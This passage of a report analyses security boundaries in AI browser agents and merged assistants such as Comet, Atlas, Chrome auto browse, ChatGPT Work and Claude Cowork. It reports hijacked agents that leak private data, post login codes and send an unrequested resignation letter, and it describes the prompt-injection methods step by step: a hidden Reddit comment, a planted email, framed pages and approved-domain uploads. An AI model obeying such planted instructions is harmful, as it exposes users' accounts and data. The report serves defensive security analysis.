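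Engineering work may cost more, though the studies don't estimate how much. Before CaMeL could plan properly, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model never sees an example. They consider this a modest, one-time job. It would take more work for a vendor with hundreds of connectors from outside companies, and someone would also have to write and maintain the security rules.

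Most of the delays are small as well. IsolateGPT's overhead was usually below 30 percent, and Jing's gate took a few milliseconds when its log was short. Waiting for a person's approval takes much longer. If an assistant needs permission while its user is in a meeting, the task stops until the meeting ends.

The most serious drawback of separation is that the assistant completes fewer tasks. If the benchmark reflects real use, a GPT-5.5 assistant with multi-CaMeL would fail about 21 more tasks in every 100. As with Copilot, customers would notice the failures but not the added protection. A vendor that left out the separation would be responding both to a real technical limit and to what its customers can observe, so the two explanations are hard to distinguish here.

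GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both on sale when OpenAI merged Operator and deep research in July 2025. Under multi-CaMeL, they could no longer complete most of their tasks, so a strict design of this kind would have made a general assistant much less useful, though a single agent might have lost fewer tasks. Technical limits are a good explanation for the absence of fixed plans in 2025, and a weaker one for late 2026. They don't explain why an agent should start a task with every connector switched on.

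### What vendors have shipped

IsolateGPT and CaMeL have reached developers mainly as research code. Wu and colleagues published IsolateGPT's code and worked with LlamaIndex, which makes a toolkit for building AI applications, to offer it as a package. CaMeL's code is also public, and Nikolaou and colleagues built their extension on it. Programmers can use this code, but it doesn't help people who subscribe to a finished assistant.

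Some commercial products have adopted parts of the idea. ChatGPT Work keeps website logins and old conversations in separate services, but its planning model can still read a stranger's email. Several coding agents have permission modes that limit what they may do without asking. In Chrome, Google uses a second model that checks the browser agent's proposed actions but does not read the web pages. This resembles Willison's division between two models.

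Google already had CaMeL, a stricter design from its own researchers, when it chose a lighter one for its browser. A plausible reason is that CaMeL prevents an agent from completing some tasks. An agent that had to settle its whole plan before seeing any pages would have trouble shopping on an unfamiliar website.

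## Browser assistants: Comet, Atlas and Chrome

A web browser holds more of a person's logins than almost any other program. From mid-2025, three companies gave browsers an assistant that could use those logins. Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet. OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025 and discontinued it the following year. Google added an agent called auto browse to Chrome in January 2026. Google had strong commercial reasons to merge everything into one assistant, yet it published a design with boundaries. Chrome is therefore a good test of how far commercial incentives shape what a company builds.

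### How browsers keep sites apart

People can safely read a dubious forum in one tab while their bank account is open in another, largely because of the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. A page's origin is the scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number in its address. If a script on the forum tries to read data from the bank's page, the browser compares the two origins and blocks the attempt unless all three parts match.

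*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same-origin policy covers only automatic transfers of data. A person may still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another, because they know what they are doing.

A browser assistant does this copying automatically. It reads the bank's page, keeps the text in its session history, and can type it into the form ten minutes later. The browser doesn't block this because no script has accessed another origin. Lee, Keum and colleagues observe in *Site Isolation is Dead* that browser extensions used to work across sites only occasionally, while agents do so routinely. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the data also passes through the chat history and the servers that run the model.

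A complete ban on working across sites would make the trip request impossible, since the dates are in the mailbox and the booking form is on the airline's site. But if the assistant may read and write anywhere, only the model's resistance to prompt injection stops instructions planted on a forum from affecting the user's bank account.

### Comet and the hidden Reddit comment

In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that a comment on the discussion site Reddit could hijack Comet. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, published the attack that August. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the page and clicked "Summarize the current webpage", Comet did the following:

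1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address.
2. It asked Perplexity to send a one-time login code to that address. It did this on Perplexity's domain with a dot added at the end, which counts as a different domain and so got around the existing login.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

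Summarising a page requires access only to that page, so there was no technical reason for Comet to be able to open Gmail during this task. Chaikin and Sahib made the same point, and recommended that browsers isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing so that nobody enters the riskier mode by accident. They also wanted browsers to mark page content as untrusted, check each action against the user's request, and ask before sensitive steps.

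Perplexity issued a first fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found a day later that it didn't fully work. The vulnerability seemed fixed by 13 August, so Brave published its findings a week later, then discovered that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed," according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Two months later, Brave found that it could also plant instructions through screenshots.

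Brave was building a similar agent and benefits when a competitor looks careless, but outsiders also found little sign of boundaries in Comet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of AI agents, rated Comet among the most autonomous agents it covered. It found no documented sandbox, no published safety results and no documented third-party testing. Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection, so it knew about the danger.

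### Logged-out mode and watch mode in Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas two months after Brave's report. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described the defences in a post and called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

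Stuckey emphasised two controls, logged-out mode and watch mode. In logged-out mode, the agent browses without the user's credentials. Stuckey recommended it for any task that doesn't need an account, and thought logged-in mode suited narrow jobs on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. Watch mode, which OpenAI had introduced with Operator, pauses the agent when the user isn't paying attention.

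Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called logged-out mode "very smart". A hijacked agent can't open the user's Gmail if it isn't signed in, however persuasive the attacker's text is. But Willison thought it was unfair to burden users with choosing between the modes, as OpenAI was doing. He also tried watch mode on GitHub and on an online bank. It didn't seem to start on either site, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another program. This was one person's quick test of a new product, but a user relying on watch mode would have had no warning that it was off.

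In logged-out mode, the agent can compare hotels but can't read the user's email about the trip. Users who want it to do both will turn on logged-in mode, which lets the agent use their accounts on every site where they are signed in, unless they follow OpenAI's suggestion to limit it to particular sites.

### An AI that searches for attacks

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company trained a language model to write prompt injections against Atlas, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. Before settling on an attack, the model could send a draft to a simulator, which returned a full record of what the Atlas agent would have done, including its reasoning. The attacking model used this record to revise the draft. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hoped to find new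 attacks before they did.

In one attack, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead.

The planted email, the request and the resignation letter all belonged to one site, the user's mailbox, so even a perfect same-origin policy would have allowed the attack. OpenAI says its agents should ask for confirmation before sending an email, but doesn't explain why this safeguard didn't stop the letter in the demonstration.

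OpenAI used the attacks to train a more resistant model and released it to all Atlas users. It published no figures on how often the attacks worked before or after the training, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reached a similar view two weeks earlier and drew a stronger conclusion. David C, writing for the centre, advised developers to focus on fixed safeguards that limit what a system can do and don't depend on a language model. Lists of forbidden phrases won't work, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He also advised companies to log what their agents do, since failed actions may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, it may be a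 bad use for a language model. OpenAI instead told users to limit logins and check confirmations carefully, while it kept improving the model and its safeguards.

David C also warned that the industry could repeat its experience with SQL injection, a database attack that parameterised queries now prevent. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s. It peaked around 2010, when few websites that relied on databases had protected them, and defaults improved only after a decade of break-ins.

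### Safe Url and the routes it leaves open

OpenAI did add one safeguard of the kind David C wanted, and based it on source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as opening a link. An attack needs both, so a designer who can't block every source can still guard the sinks.

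Safe Url guards links, the route by which Rehberger and Radware each got private information out of ChatGPT. OpenAI decided against a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites will forward a visitor to another address, and because a strict list would cause so many false alarms that people would learn to click past them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes what it does instead:

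1. A crawler, which visits public pages much as a search engine does, builds an index of addresses. It has no access to anyone's conversations.
2. When the agent wants to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it.
4. If not, the agent must try something else, or the user sees a warning.

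In Atlas, the same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks. OpenAI claims only that it stops data from leaking quietly through the address itself. An attacker might still leak data that way one letter at a time, as in Ayush Paul's attack on Claude. Each page could be public and in the index, so a check that considers addresses one at a time could miss the message in their order.

The table compares Safe Url with two other defences, logged-out mode and the site limits Google designed for Chrome. The entries are inferred from the companies' descriptions, not from tests.

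| Attack | Logged-out mode | Safe Url | Google's limits on sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Reddit comment makes the agent read Gmail and post a login code | Stops it, because the agent can't open the mailbox | Little help, because the data leaves in a posted comment | Should stop it, because Gmail has nothing to do with the request |
| An email makes the agent send a resignation letter | Stops it, but the agent can't write the out-of-office reply either | No help, because no link is involved | No help, because the task needs the mailbox |
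| A page makes the agent put private data into a web address | Limits what there is to steal | Blocks the address or asks the user | A separate check allows only known, public addresses |

### Google's design for Chrome

Google published its security design on 8 December 2025, the same day as David C's advice and before releasing auto browse. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, accepts that the model that plans the agent's actions is vulnerable because it has to read web pages. Google therefore put two main controls around it.

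The User Alignment Critic is a second model that checks each action the planner proposes. It receives a description of the action but no raw page content, so a malicious page can't feed it instructions directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's request, the critic vetoes it and the planner has to revise its plan. Parker credits Willison's two-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations, though Chrome's planner can change its plan after reading a page.

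The other control limits which sites the agent can reach. For each task, a gating function that doesn't read web content sorts the relevant origins into two sets. The agent may read pages from the read-only set, and may also click and type on pages from the read-writable set. Chrome doesn't send the model content from any other origin, including adverts that those origins have placed in a permitted page.

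For the trip request, the gate might make the webmail site read-only and the airline's site read-writable. A hijacked agent then couldn't send mail or open the user's bank site. But the gate can't identify the relevant booking site until the planner has read the email. If a fraudulent email recommends a fraudulent booking site, the planner will propose that site, and the gate may approve it as relevant because its only information is that the user wants to book a trip.

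Some of the remaining safeguards are fixed rules. Chrome checks a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. The agent can sign in through Google's password manager with the user's permission, but the model never has direct access to the stored passwords. Parker promises only that the agent "will try to" pause before making purchases or sending messages. The design is mixed by David C's standard, because the browser enforces the limits but models still judge what is relevant.

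Google didn't ship all of it at first. Parker wrote that the initial version tracked only the read-writable set because the right balance was hard to find without seeing how people used the agent, and that Google would adjust the system to reduce "unnecessary friction". That version lacked the distinction between sites the agent may only read and sites where it may act, a distinction that would keep the agent from sending mail during the trip request.

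Auto browse arrived on 28 January 2026 as a preview for subscribers to Google's paid AI plans, as SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026) reported. In August, Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, confirmed that auto browse used the critic and described limits on origins, but didn't say whether Google had added the read-only set. By October, paying subscribers in India could use it too, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

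### What researchers found in 2026

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), of the University of Washington, tested seven browser assistants in late January and early February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They built a web page that displayed a second site inside a frame. When the user asked for a summary, hidden text instructed the agent to include the framed content and enter the summary into a form, which was then automatically submitted to the attacker.

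The full attack worked on Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome all met the conditions for it, so only the models' resistance to the injection prevented it. The attack needs a sensitive site that lets other sites embed it in a frame, and many sensitive sites don't. But the attack can also work in reverse, with a malicious advert stealing data from the page that embeds it.

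The result for Chrome is disappointing, because Google's published design included hiding unrelated frames. The missing read-only set could be the reason, or the tests may have used Gemini's ordinary side panel, since auto browse was only days old.

Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security but more limited agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned most strongly against Claude for Chrome, which could insert its own code into web pages. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded their work, although Brave and Firefox did well for the same reason as Edge. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported their findings to all the companies. Google, Microsoft and Brave replied thoughtfully, while OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack.

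Wang and colleagues measured how often browser agents leak private data. In each run, the agent handled private information on one page, such as an imitation pharmacy site, and then did a harmless task on another, such as commenting on a post. The researchers had planted instructions on the second page to reveal that information. Atlas leaked it in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet in 92 of 150 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers did not test Chrome.

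Atlas was running GPT-5.5, which had resisted all 949 attacks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the attacks, which Wang and colleagues wrote to look like a natural part of each page. On imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controls the whole page and a request for personal details looks normal, Atlas leaked the information in 29 of 30 runs. The pages were mostly artificial and each combination of sites had only three runs, but this is good evidence that a model's score on one set of attacks is a poor predictor of its score on another.

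Wang and colleagues also built SOPGuard, a defence for an open-source browser. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels over to whatever the agent writes. If the agent tries to enter labelled data on a different site, it stops and asks the user. Leaks in their benchmark fell to zero, tasks succeeded about as often as before, and running time rose by 2 to 6 percent.

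Technical limits therefore do little to justify having no boundary between sites. A boundary would interrupt the user, though, since the trip request would trigger a prompt when the agent copied dates from the mailbox to the airline's site. Google's gate is weaker but interrupts users less, because it determines which sites belong to the task without asking them.

Chrome has also had security problems that limits on sites were not meant to solve. Paganini (2026) reported in *Chrome security flaw enabled spying via Gemini Live assistant* that Palo Alto Networks had found a way for a malicious browser extension to take over the Gemini panel. The attacker could then reach files on the user's computer. Google fixed the flaw in early January, before it launched auto browse. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that extensions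 could also manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome in another way. Both attacks require the user to install a malicious extension first. But an extension that takes over an agent can do whatever the agent can, so adding an agent makes an old kind of attack more damaging.

### Why companies wanted the browser

All three companies had commercial reasons to want access to the user's whole browsing session. OpenAI wrote that its agent could work in "the same space, context, and data" as the user. Berschadski wrote that the browser suits AI agents because it "holds the context of an employee's workday". Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said in a podcast interview in April 2025 that one reason to build a browser was to collect data from outside Perplexity's own app and understand users better. He said Perplexity might use the resulting profile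 to show them adverts.

Google also wanted its agent to shop. In *The new era of browsing*, Tabriz announced auto browse with an example in which it finds party supplies that match a photo, adds them to a cart and applies discount codes. Tabriz also promised support for a shopping standard that Google had developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target, and described links to Gmail, Google Shopping and Google Flights. The post doesn't mention advertising, but Google earns most of its money from adverts and has an obvious interest in keeping people's shopping inside its own browser. Shops have noticed that AI browsers could come between them and their customers. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

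A browser assistant also has the advantage of opening beside whatever page the user is reading. Google could offer this to existing Chrome users, while OpenAI and Perplexity had to persuade people to install a new browser first. None of the three companies cites this placement as its motive, but it would help explain why two AI companies took on something as expensive as a browser. Roesner told the University of Washington that companies were releasing these products because of "competitive pressure". That is an informed outsider's opinion, and demand also played a part, since Comet reportedly had more than a million people on its waiting list before release.

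These motives all favour an agent with wide access, and Google had them at least as strongly as its rivals. It still built a critic and a gate for ordinary subscribers, apparently without a law or a large customer requiring it. This counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that a vendor leaves out any boundary that makes its product less convenient.

A better explanation takes into account what each vendor stood to lose. Billions of people already used Chrome and trusted it with their passwords, so a wave of hijacked agents could have damaged a business far larger than auto browse. Google therefore bore a larger share of the losses than a newcomer would. Perplexity had few users to lose and needed to attract attention, and it released the agent with the fewest documented boundaries. Google's boundaries were also easier to build because its security team had spent years separating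 sites inside Chrome. Yet Google launched without the read-only set, the part of the design it expected to cause friction, even though its own engineers had already explained why it was needed.

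## OpenAI's 2026 merger of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas

In 2026 OpenAI combined ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its Atlas browser into one desktop application. The company's motives are better documented than those behind the earlier mergers, which outsiders mostly had to infer from product announcements. Journalists quoted an internal memo, and OpenAI's managers discussed the plan while carrying it out.

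### From the memo to the release

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told employees in the memo that the company had been "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks", which had slowed it down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted. A stack is the set of software layers underneath a product. If three apps each have their own, engineers may have to build or repair the same feature three times. The Wall Street Journal quoted the memo in March, and OpenAI confirmed the plan on 19 March (Méndez and Dey, *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience*, Reuters, 2026).

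According to the Journal, executives also hoped that a single app would help them compete with Anthropic. Simo had already told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call", and that "side quests" must not distract OpenAI from productivity software, especially for businesses. Current and former employees complained that OpenAI had run too many projects at once and often moved computing power between teams at short notice, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting. Simo was more positive in public, writing on X that when new bets such as Codex start to work, a company should "double down on them and avoid distractions".

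*Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026), published in April, is an interview with the managers of Codex, the planned foundation of the new app. Codex's product lead, Alexander Embiricos, said the goal was to have "no modes." He wanted to bring the Codex agent to ChatGPT's 900 million users without making them learn anything new.

By early June the merger was weeks away, and OpenAI presented it as part of a push into the enterprise market (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks*). *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026) summarises a Financial Times article, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, that connected the redesign with OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. According to the article, OpenAI's 2 million business customers supplied about 40 percent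 of its revenue, and that share could reach 50 percent by the end of the year. Most people used ChatGPT for free, and executives saw it as a way to introduce them to more valuable products. The redesign would guide them toward coding tools, image generation and apps from partners such as Booking.com and the design service Canva (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App*).

OpenAI released the merged app on 9 July, together with ChatGPT Work. The company announced the end of Atlas the same day and gave users until 9 August to move to another browser.

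### Which reasons come from OpenAI

| Reason for the merger | What OpenAI or its managers said openly | What rests on press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spread over too many apps | OpenAI confirmed the plan to merge them | The wording of Simo's memo |
| Codex was succeeding | Simo's post on X and the interview with Heath | |
| Rivalry with Anthropic | | Simo's "wake-up call" remark and the executives' hopes |
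| Business revenue | OpenAI described an enterprise push | The revenue shares and the link to the share sale |
| Steering users to partners and paid products | | Accounts from current and former employees |

The memo is good evidence because Simo wrote it for employees, who would know whether the company had too many apps. But a manager announcing a reorganisation has reason to choose the explanation staff will accept most easily, and a need to simplify is easier to accept than a need for more revenue before selling shares. The two reasons don't conflict, since a company that wants to win business customers from Anthropic will want to develop its products faster.

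Anthropic was a serious rival. Its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by February 2026, according to *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* (Harvey, 2026). Anthropic also had a desktop app that already combined several products, so OpenAI was partly copying a design that seemed to be succeeding.

Steering users toward partners is the least certain of these motives. Neither Goria nor Harvey says what Canva or Booking.com would pay OpenAI, if anything. The product also did little steering at first. About three weeks after the release, Shlok asked ChatGPT Work to find flights and hotels. It searched the web and ignored several travel plugins that weren't installed. It didn't offer the Expedia plugin even when Shlok mentioned Expedia by name. Offering these plugins would have been an obvious way to send customers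 to partners if that were OpenAI's main reason for the merger.

There is also some evidence of user demand. In March, The Decoder guessed that only a few percent of Codex use had nothing to do with coding. By July, more than 1 million of Codex's 5 million or so weekly users were using it for work outside software development, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). These people had chosen a tool designed for programmers, so they probably wanted an agent that could do more than chat, though not necessarily one that combined coding, email and browsing.

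In the quoted passages of the memo, Simo justified the merger on grounds of speed and quality and did not mention security. "Quality" might include security, but Simo didn't say so. Méndez and Dey, Goria and Harvey don't mention security either, as a reason for the merger or as a possible drawback. OpenAI did discuss security in the July announcement, in a section addressed to organisations, so its absence from the memo passages doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the risk, only that security was not prominent among the reasons it gave for merging.

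### What the merged app shares

The desktop app has three modes. Chat answers questions, Work carries out longer tasks, and Codex is for software development. The table compares them on the four layers a product can unify.

| Layer | Chat and Work | Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | One ChatGPT view with a toggle | Separate views in one app |
| Context and memory | One list of chats and the same projects; Work can look up old chats | Separate histories; unclear whether Codex can look up ChatGPT's |
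| Credentials | The same plugin directory | The same plugin directory and built-in browser; unclear whether they share the browser's logins |
| Place where actions run | Work has a cloud computer or the user's own; the built-in browser opens from Work, not Chat | Both can run on the user's computer; unclear whether they share a sandbox there |

OpenAI was thus still some way from Embiricos's goal of having no modes. *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, an OpenAI help page updated well after the launch, still lists Chat, Work and Codex as three separate choices. According to Shlok, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has confirmed that Chat and Work will merge by the end of 2026.

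Context moves fairly freely between Chat and Work. A Work task started from a project can use the project's files and instructions, and Shlok found that every new task also receives a compressed summary of recent tasks. At launch, Work tasks done in the cloud did not appear in the desktop app, and desktop tasks stayed on the computer where the user had started them. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation of this as an unsuccessful attempt to clarify the product. Cloud tasks now appear on all of a user's devices, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have presented the earlier separation as a protection, so it was probably an unfinished feature.

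Each Work task has its own folder. Shlok found that the agent doesn't look through other tasks' folders unless explicitly told to, but that it can then find and change files there. Shlok gave that instruction as the user, so this doesn't show that an attacker could do the same. But Shlok describes no safeguard that would stop the agent from opening those folders if it mistook a line in a hotel's email for the user's own words.

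OpenAI keeps Codex's history separate from ChatGPT's. The help page mainly describes how this separation appears to the user in the app. It does not make clear whether the Codex agent receives ChatGPT's profile of the user or can search old chats, which matters more for security than how the app displays the histories.

Plugins link all three modes to outside services. OpenAI currently uses "plugin" to mean a package that can contain connectors, written instructions for a kind of task, or both. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a user who installs one must still authorise each service that requires a login before ChatGPT can access their account, and the service's own limits on reading and writing continue to apply. ChatGPT then uses the plugin automatically whenever it seems relevant.

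This access is narrower than giving the assistant every password, but broader than least privilege. If a user connects Gmail to find an email about a trip, the connection remains after the trip is booked, and the assistant may use it for a later, unrelated request if it considers the mailbox relevant. OpenAI does not specify whether a Gmail connection authorised in Chat works immediately in Codex. However, it announced in its August *ChatGPT Business* release notes that Codex and Work can both use one Apple Messages plugin, which can read a Mac user's text messages and send new ones.

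Work can also start a task when a new Gmail message arrives. In EchoLeak, the malicious email had no effect until the victim asked Copilot a question, whereas with an email trigger the attacker's message starts the agent. The user has to set up the trigger first, and any approval requirements still apply. In large organisations an administrator has to allow such triggers, but Plus and Pro subscribers do not need this permission.

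### A test browser that gained logins

The merger most clearly reduced separation in the desktop app's browser. Before the merger, Codex had an in-app browser for checking websites that a programmer was building. In May 2026 this browser had no cookies, extensions or user profile, according to *Codex for Chrome* (2026). A malicious page could still try to hijack Codex through it, but no bank or mailbox would be signed in there.

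For sites that needed a login, Codex could use a Google Chrome extension, which gave it the user's existing sessions and asked for approval for each domain. For public pages, OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* told developers to first try the in-app browser, which did not have their logins.

In July the in-app browser gained passkey sign-in, which replaces passwords, and a password manager that fills in forms. *OpenAI bündelt Codex, ChatGPT Work und Browser in einer App* (Chris, 2026) lists both among the features at launch. OpenAI was about to close Atlas, so the new app had to take over at least some of its work, and a browser that can't sign in to websites can't do much shopping or office work. The in-app browser had been a tool for testing web pages and was now also one for running errands, which requires far more access.

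The built-in browser still keeps its cookies separate from Chrome's, and ChatGPT asks before using a new website, unless the user has already allowed the site or chosen a more permissive setting. Users can also clear their logins. But OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a single browser that opens from either Work or Codex, and does not say whether each mode has its own logins. If the modes share logins, a programmer who signs in to a travel site while using Work is also signed in to that site in the browser Codex uses to test unfamiliar code. Separate logins would prevent this, but if OpenAI keeps them separate, it hasn't told its customers.

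OpenAI could give each mode its own browser profile, much as Chrome lets family members share a computer without sharing logins. Programmers who test signed-in pages would have to sign in twice, but that is a minor inconvenience. So if the modes do share logins, technical need is a poor explanation.

The browser for cloud tasks has stronger boundaries and hides the user's logins from the agent. The user types a password into a form that sends it directly to the browser, and a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the browser then keeps cookies instead of the password, and the user can delete them site by site. Shlok found a record of which sites the agent may act on and whether it may move files to or from them. Entries can be general or apply to a single conversation, so a permission doesn't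 always have to outlast the task that needed it.

Security may not be the main reason OpenAI kept conversations, files and memory off the agent's computer. Shlok, who was guessing from outside the company, offered three explanations: giving an agent unrestricted access to all of them would be unsafe, OpenAI would have had to rebuild systems that already served a billion people, and it wanted to keep control of how the product looks and works. If the second is right, some of the boundaries exist because removing them was too much work.

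Another drawback of the cloud browser is that some sites don't work in it. Amazon's American site refused to serve it, and Google Photos repeatedly timed out. Both tasks worked when Shlok ran them in local mode, where the agent works directly on the user's computer. People who run into such refusals will switch to local mode, which has fewer boundaries. OpenAI can't fully prevent this, because Amazon decides which browsers it will serve.

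### Anthropic's bundled app

Anthropic had put Claude chat, Claude Code and Claude Cowork into one desktop app before OpenAI's merger. Cowork is an agent for office work. Like Claude Code, it can work with the user's files, but it is designed to be used without knowing how to program.

Tools that share a window can still have different permissions, and Cowork, Claude chat and Claude Code appear to have at least some separate limits. By default, Cowork can contact only listed internet domains, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to send files to a stranger. Claude chat has used a different rule, based on where an address came from. Claude Code has its own settings for what it may do without asking.

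In January 2026 the security firm Prompt Armor noticed that Cowork's list of approved sites included Anthropic's own servers, where any customer can upload files with an access key. Willison explains that the firm's researchers put their own key into a hidden instruction, and Cowork uploaded the user's files to an account that an attacker could read. EchoLeak had exploited much the same mistake in Microsoft's list. Vendors seem to trust their own services too easily when they write such lists.

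Neither The Decoder nor Willison says whether the parts of Anthropic's app share logins, so that Cowork can open a mailbox the user connected in Claude chat, or whether Cowork and Claude Code run in the same sandbox. Anthropic's app therefore shows that a company can bundle products and still limit them differently, but it doesn't show that Anthropic separates its products better than OpenAI does.

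### Can one codebase be safer?

Merging products can improve security as well as weaken it. When three apps each have their own version of a safeguard, engineers can fix one and forget another. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's iPhone app at first lacked the company's check on images. With one codebase, a fix is more likely to reach all users. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended keeping protection mechanisms small and simple so that people can inspect them.

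OpenAI has made part of this argument itself. Its white paper on connector security says that custom connectors follow the same principles as the rest, with "consistent controls and governance across integrations". On the desktop, Work inherited the controls that administrators already had for Codex, so companies did not need to learn an entirely new system. When OpenAI closed Atlas, it told users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that browsers need ongoing security maintenance. It gave this as a reason to leave a browser that might stop receiving updates, not as a reason for closing Atlas, but having one fewer browser to maintain is still a saving.

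The merger simplified the products less than this argument requires. ChatGPT can still use the web through the built-in browser, the Chrome extension or the cloud browser, and each handles logins differently. Work and Codex each have one administrator switch for the cloud and another for the user's computer, and there are more switches for browsing, network access and plugins. A company can therefore allow cloud tasks while keeping agents off its laptops, but a reviewer has many combinations to check. Seven weeks after the launch, Willison, who has written about these products for years, still called ChatGPT Work "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful". An ordinary customer is unlikely to understand its boundaries better than he does.

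Work and Codex, which together reportedly passed 10 million users within three weeks, run on the same underlying agent software. A serious bug in that software could expose programmers' private code and office workers' mail at the same time. But a single fix would protect both groups, and security researchers give widely used software more attention. Whether the shared software is safer depends on how quickly OpenAI finds and fixes its flaws.

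Most of the security benefit comes from sharing code, and products can share code without sharing access. OpenAI already does something like this with widgets, small interactive panels that outside developers can show inside a conversation. All widgets run in a sandbox that OpenAI controls, but each receives only the data that its connector or the user passes to it.

OpenAI could treat its own products the same way, with one browser program that keeps separate logins for Work and Codex, and one sandbox program that starts a fresh copy for each task. Engineers would still have only one version of each to repair, so this would preserve most of the speed and quality that Simo wanted. Users would sometimes have to sign in twice or move a file by hand, and could use the products less as a result. The memo's argument against "too many apps and stacks" is a good reason to merge the code, but not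 to let the merged parts share a user's accounts.

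## Restrictions offered as options: Lockdown Mode, admin controls and permission modes

Some of the boundaries that merged assistants lack by default are already available as settings. Once a vendor offers a restriction as an option, technical difficulty no longer explains why most customers go without it. Either the restriction makes the product less useful, or the vendor thinks those customers don't need it. Default settings are therefore some evidence of what a vendor expects each market to accept.

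### What Lockdown Mode turns off

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that makes it harder for an attacker to get data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommended it for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives at prominent organisations, and called it unnecessary for most people. At first it was available only on plans for large companies, schools and healthcare providers. In June OpenAI began extending it to ChatGPT Business, a self-service plan for companies, and to personal accounts. The personal accounts include free ones, according to a notice that Willison (2026) quoted.

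The first two columns below are based on OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. The third is an inference from earlier attacks and OpenAI's stated aim of limiting outbound requests.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | How data could leave through it |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | The address of a live page can carry data |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web | An image's address can carry data too |
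| Deep research and agent mode | Off | Both open many pages, and agent mode also fills in forms |
| Code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access, and the user can't approve any | A program can contact an outside server |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | The request for a file can carry data |
| Connected apps, on personal and Business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections | A search, a message or a shared file can reach an outsider |

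Lockdown Mode removes only one part of the lethal trifecta, the means of sending data out. Rehberger and Aim Security had used images to steal data, and Radware had used web addresses. Memory and file uploads stay on, so ChatGPT can still hold a lot of private information. It can also still read a planted instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file, which might make its answer wrong.

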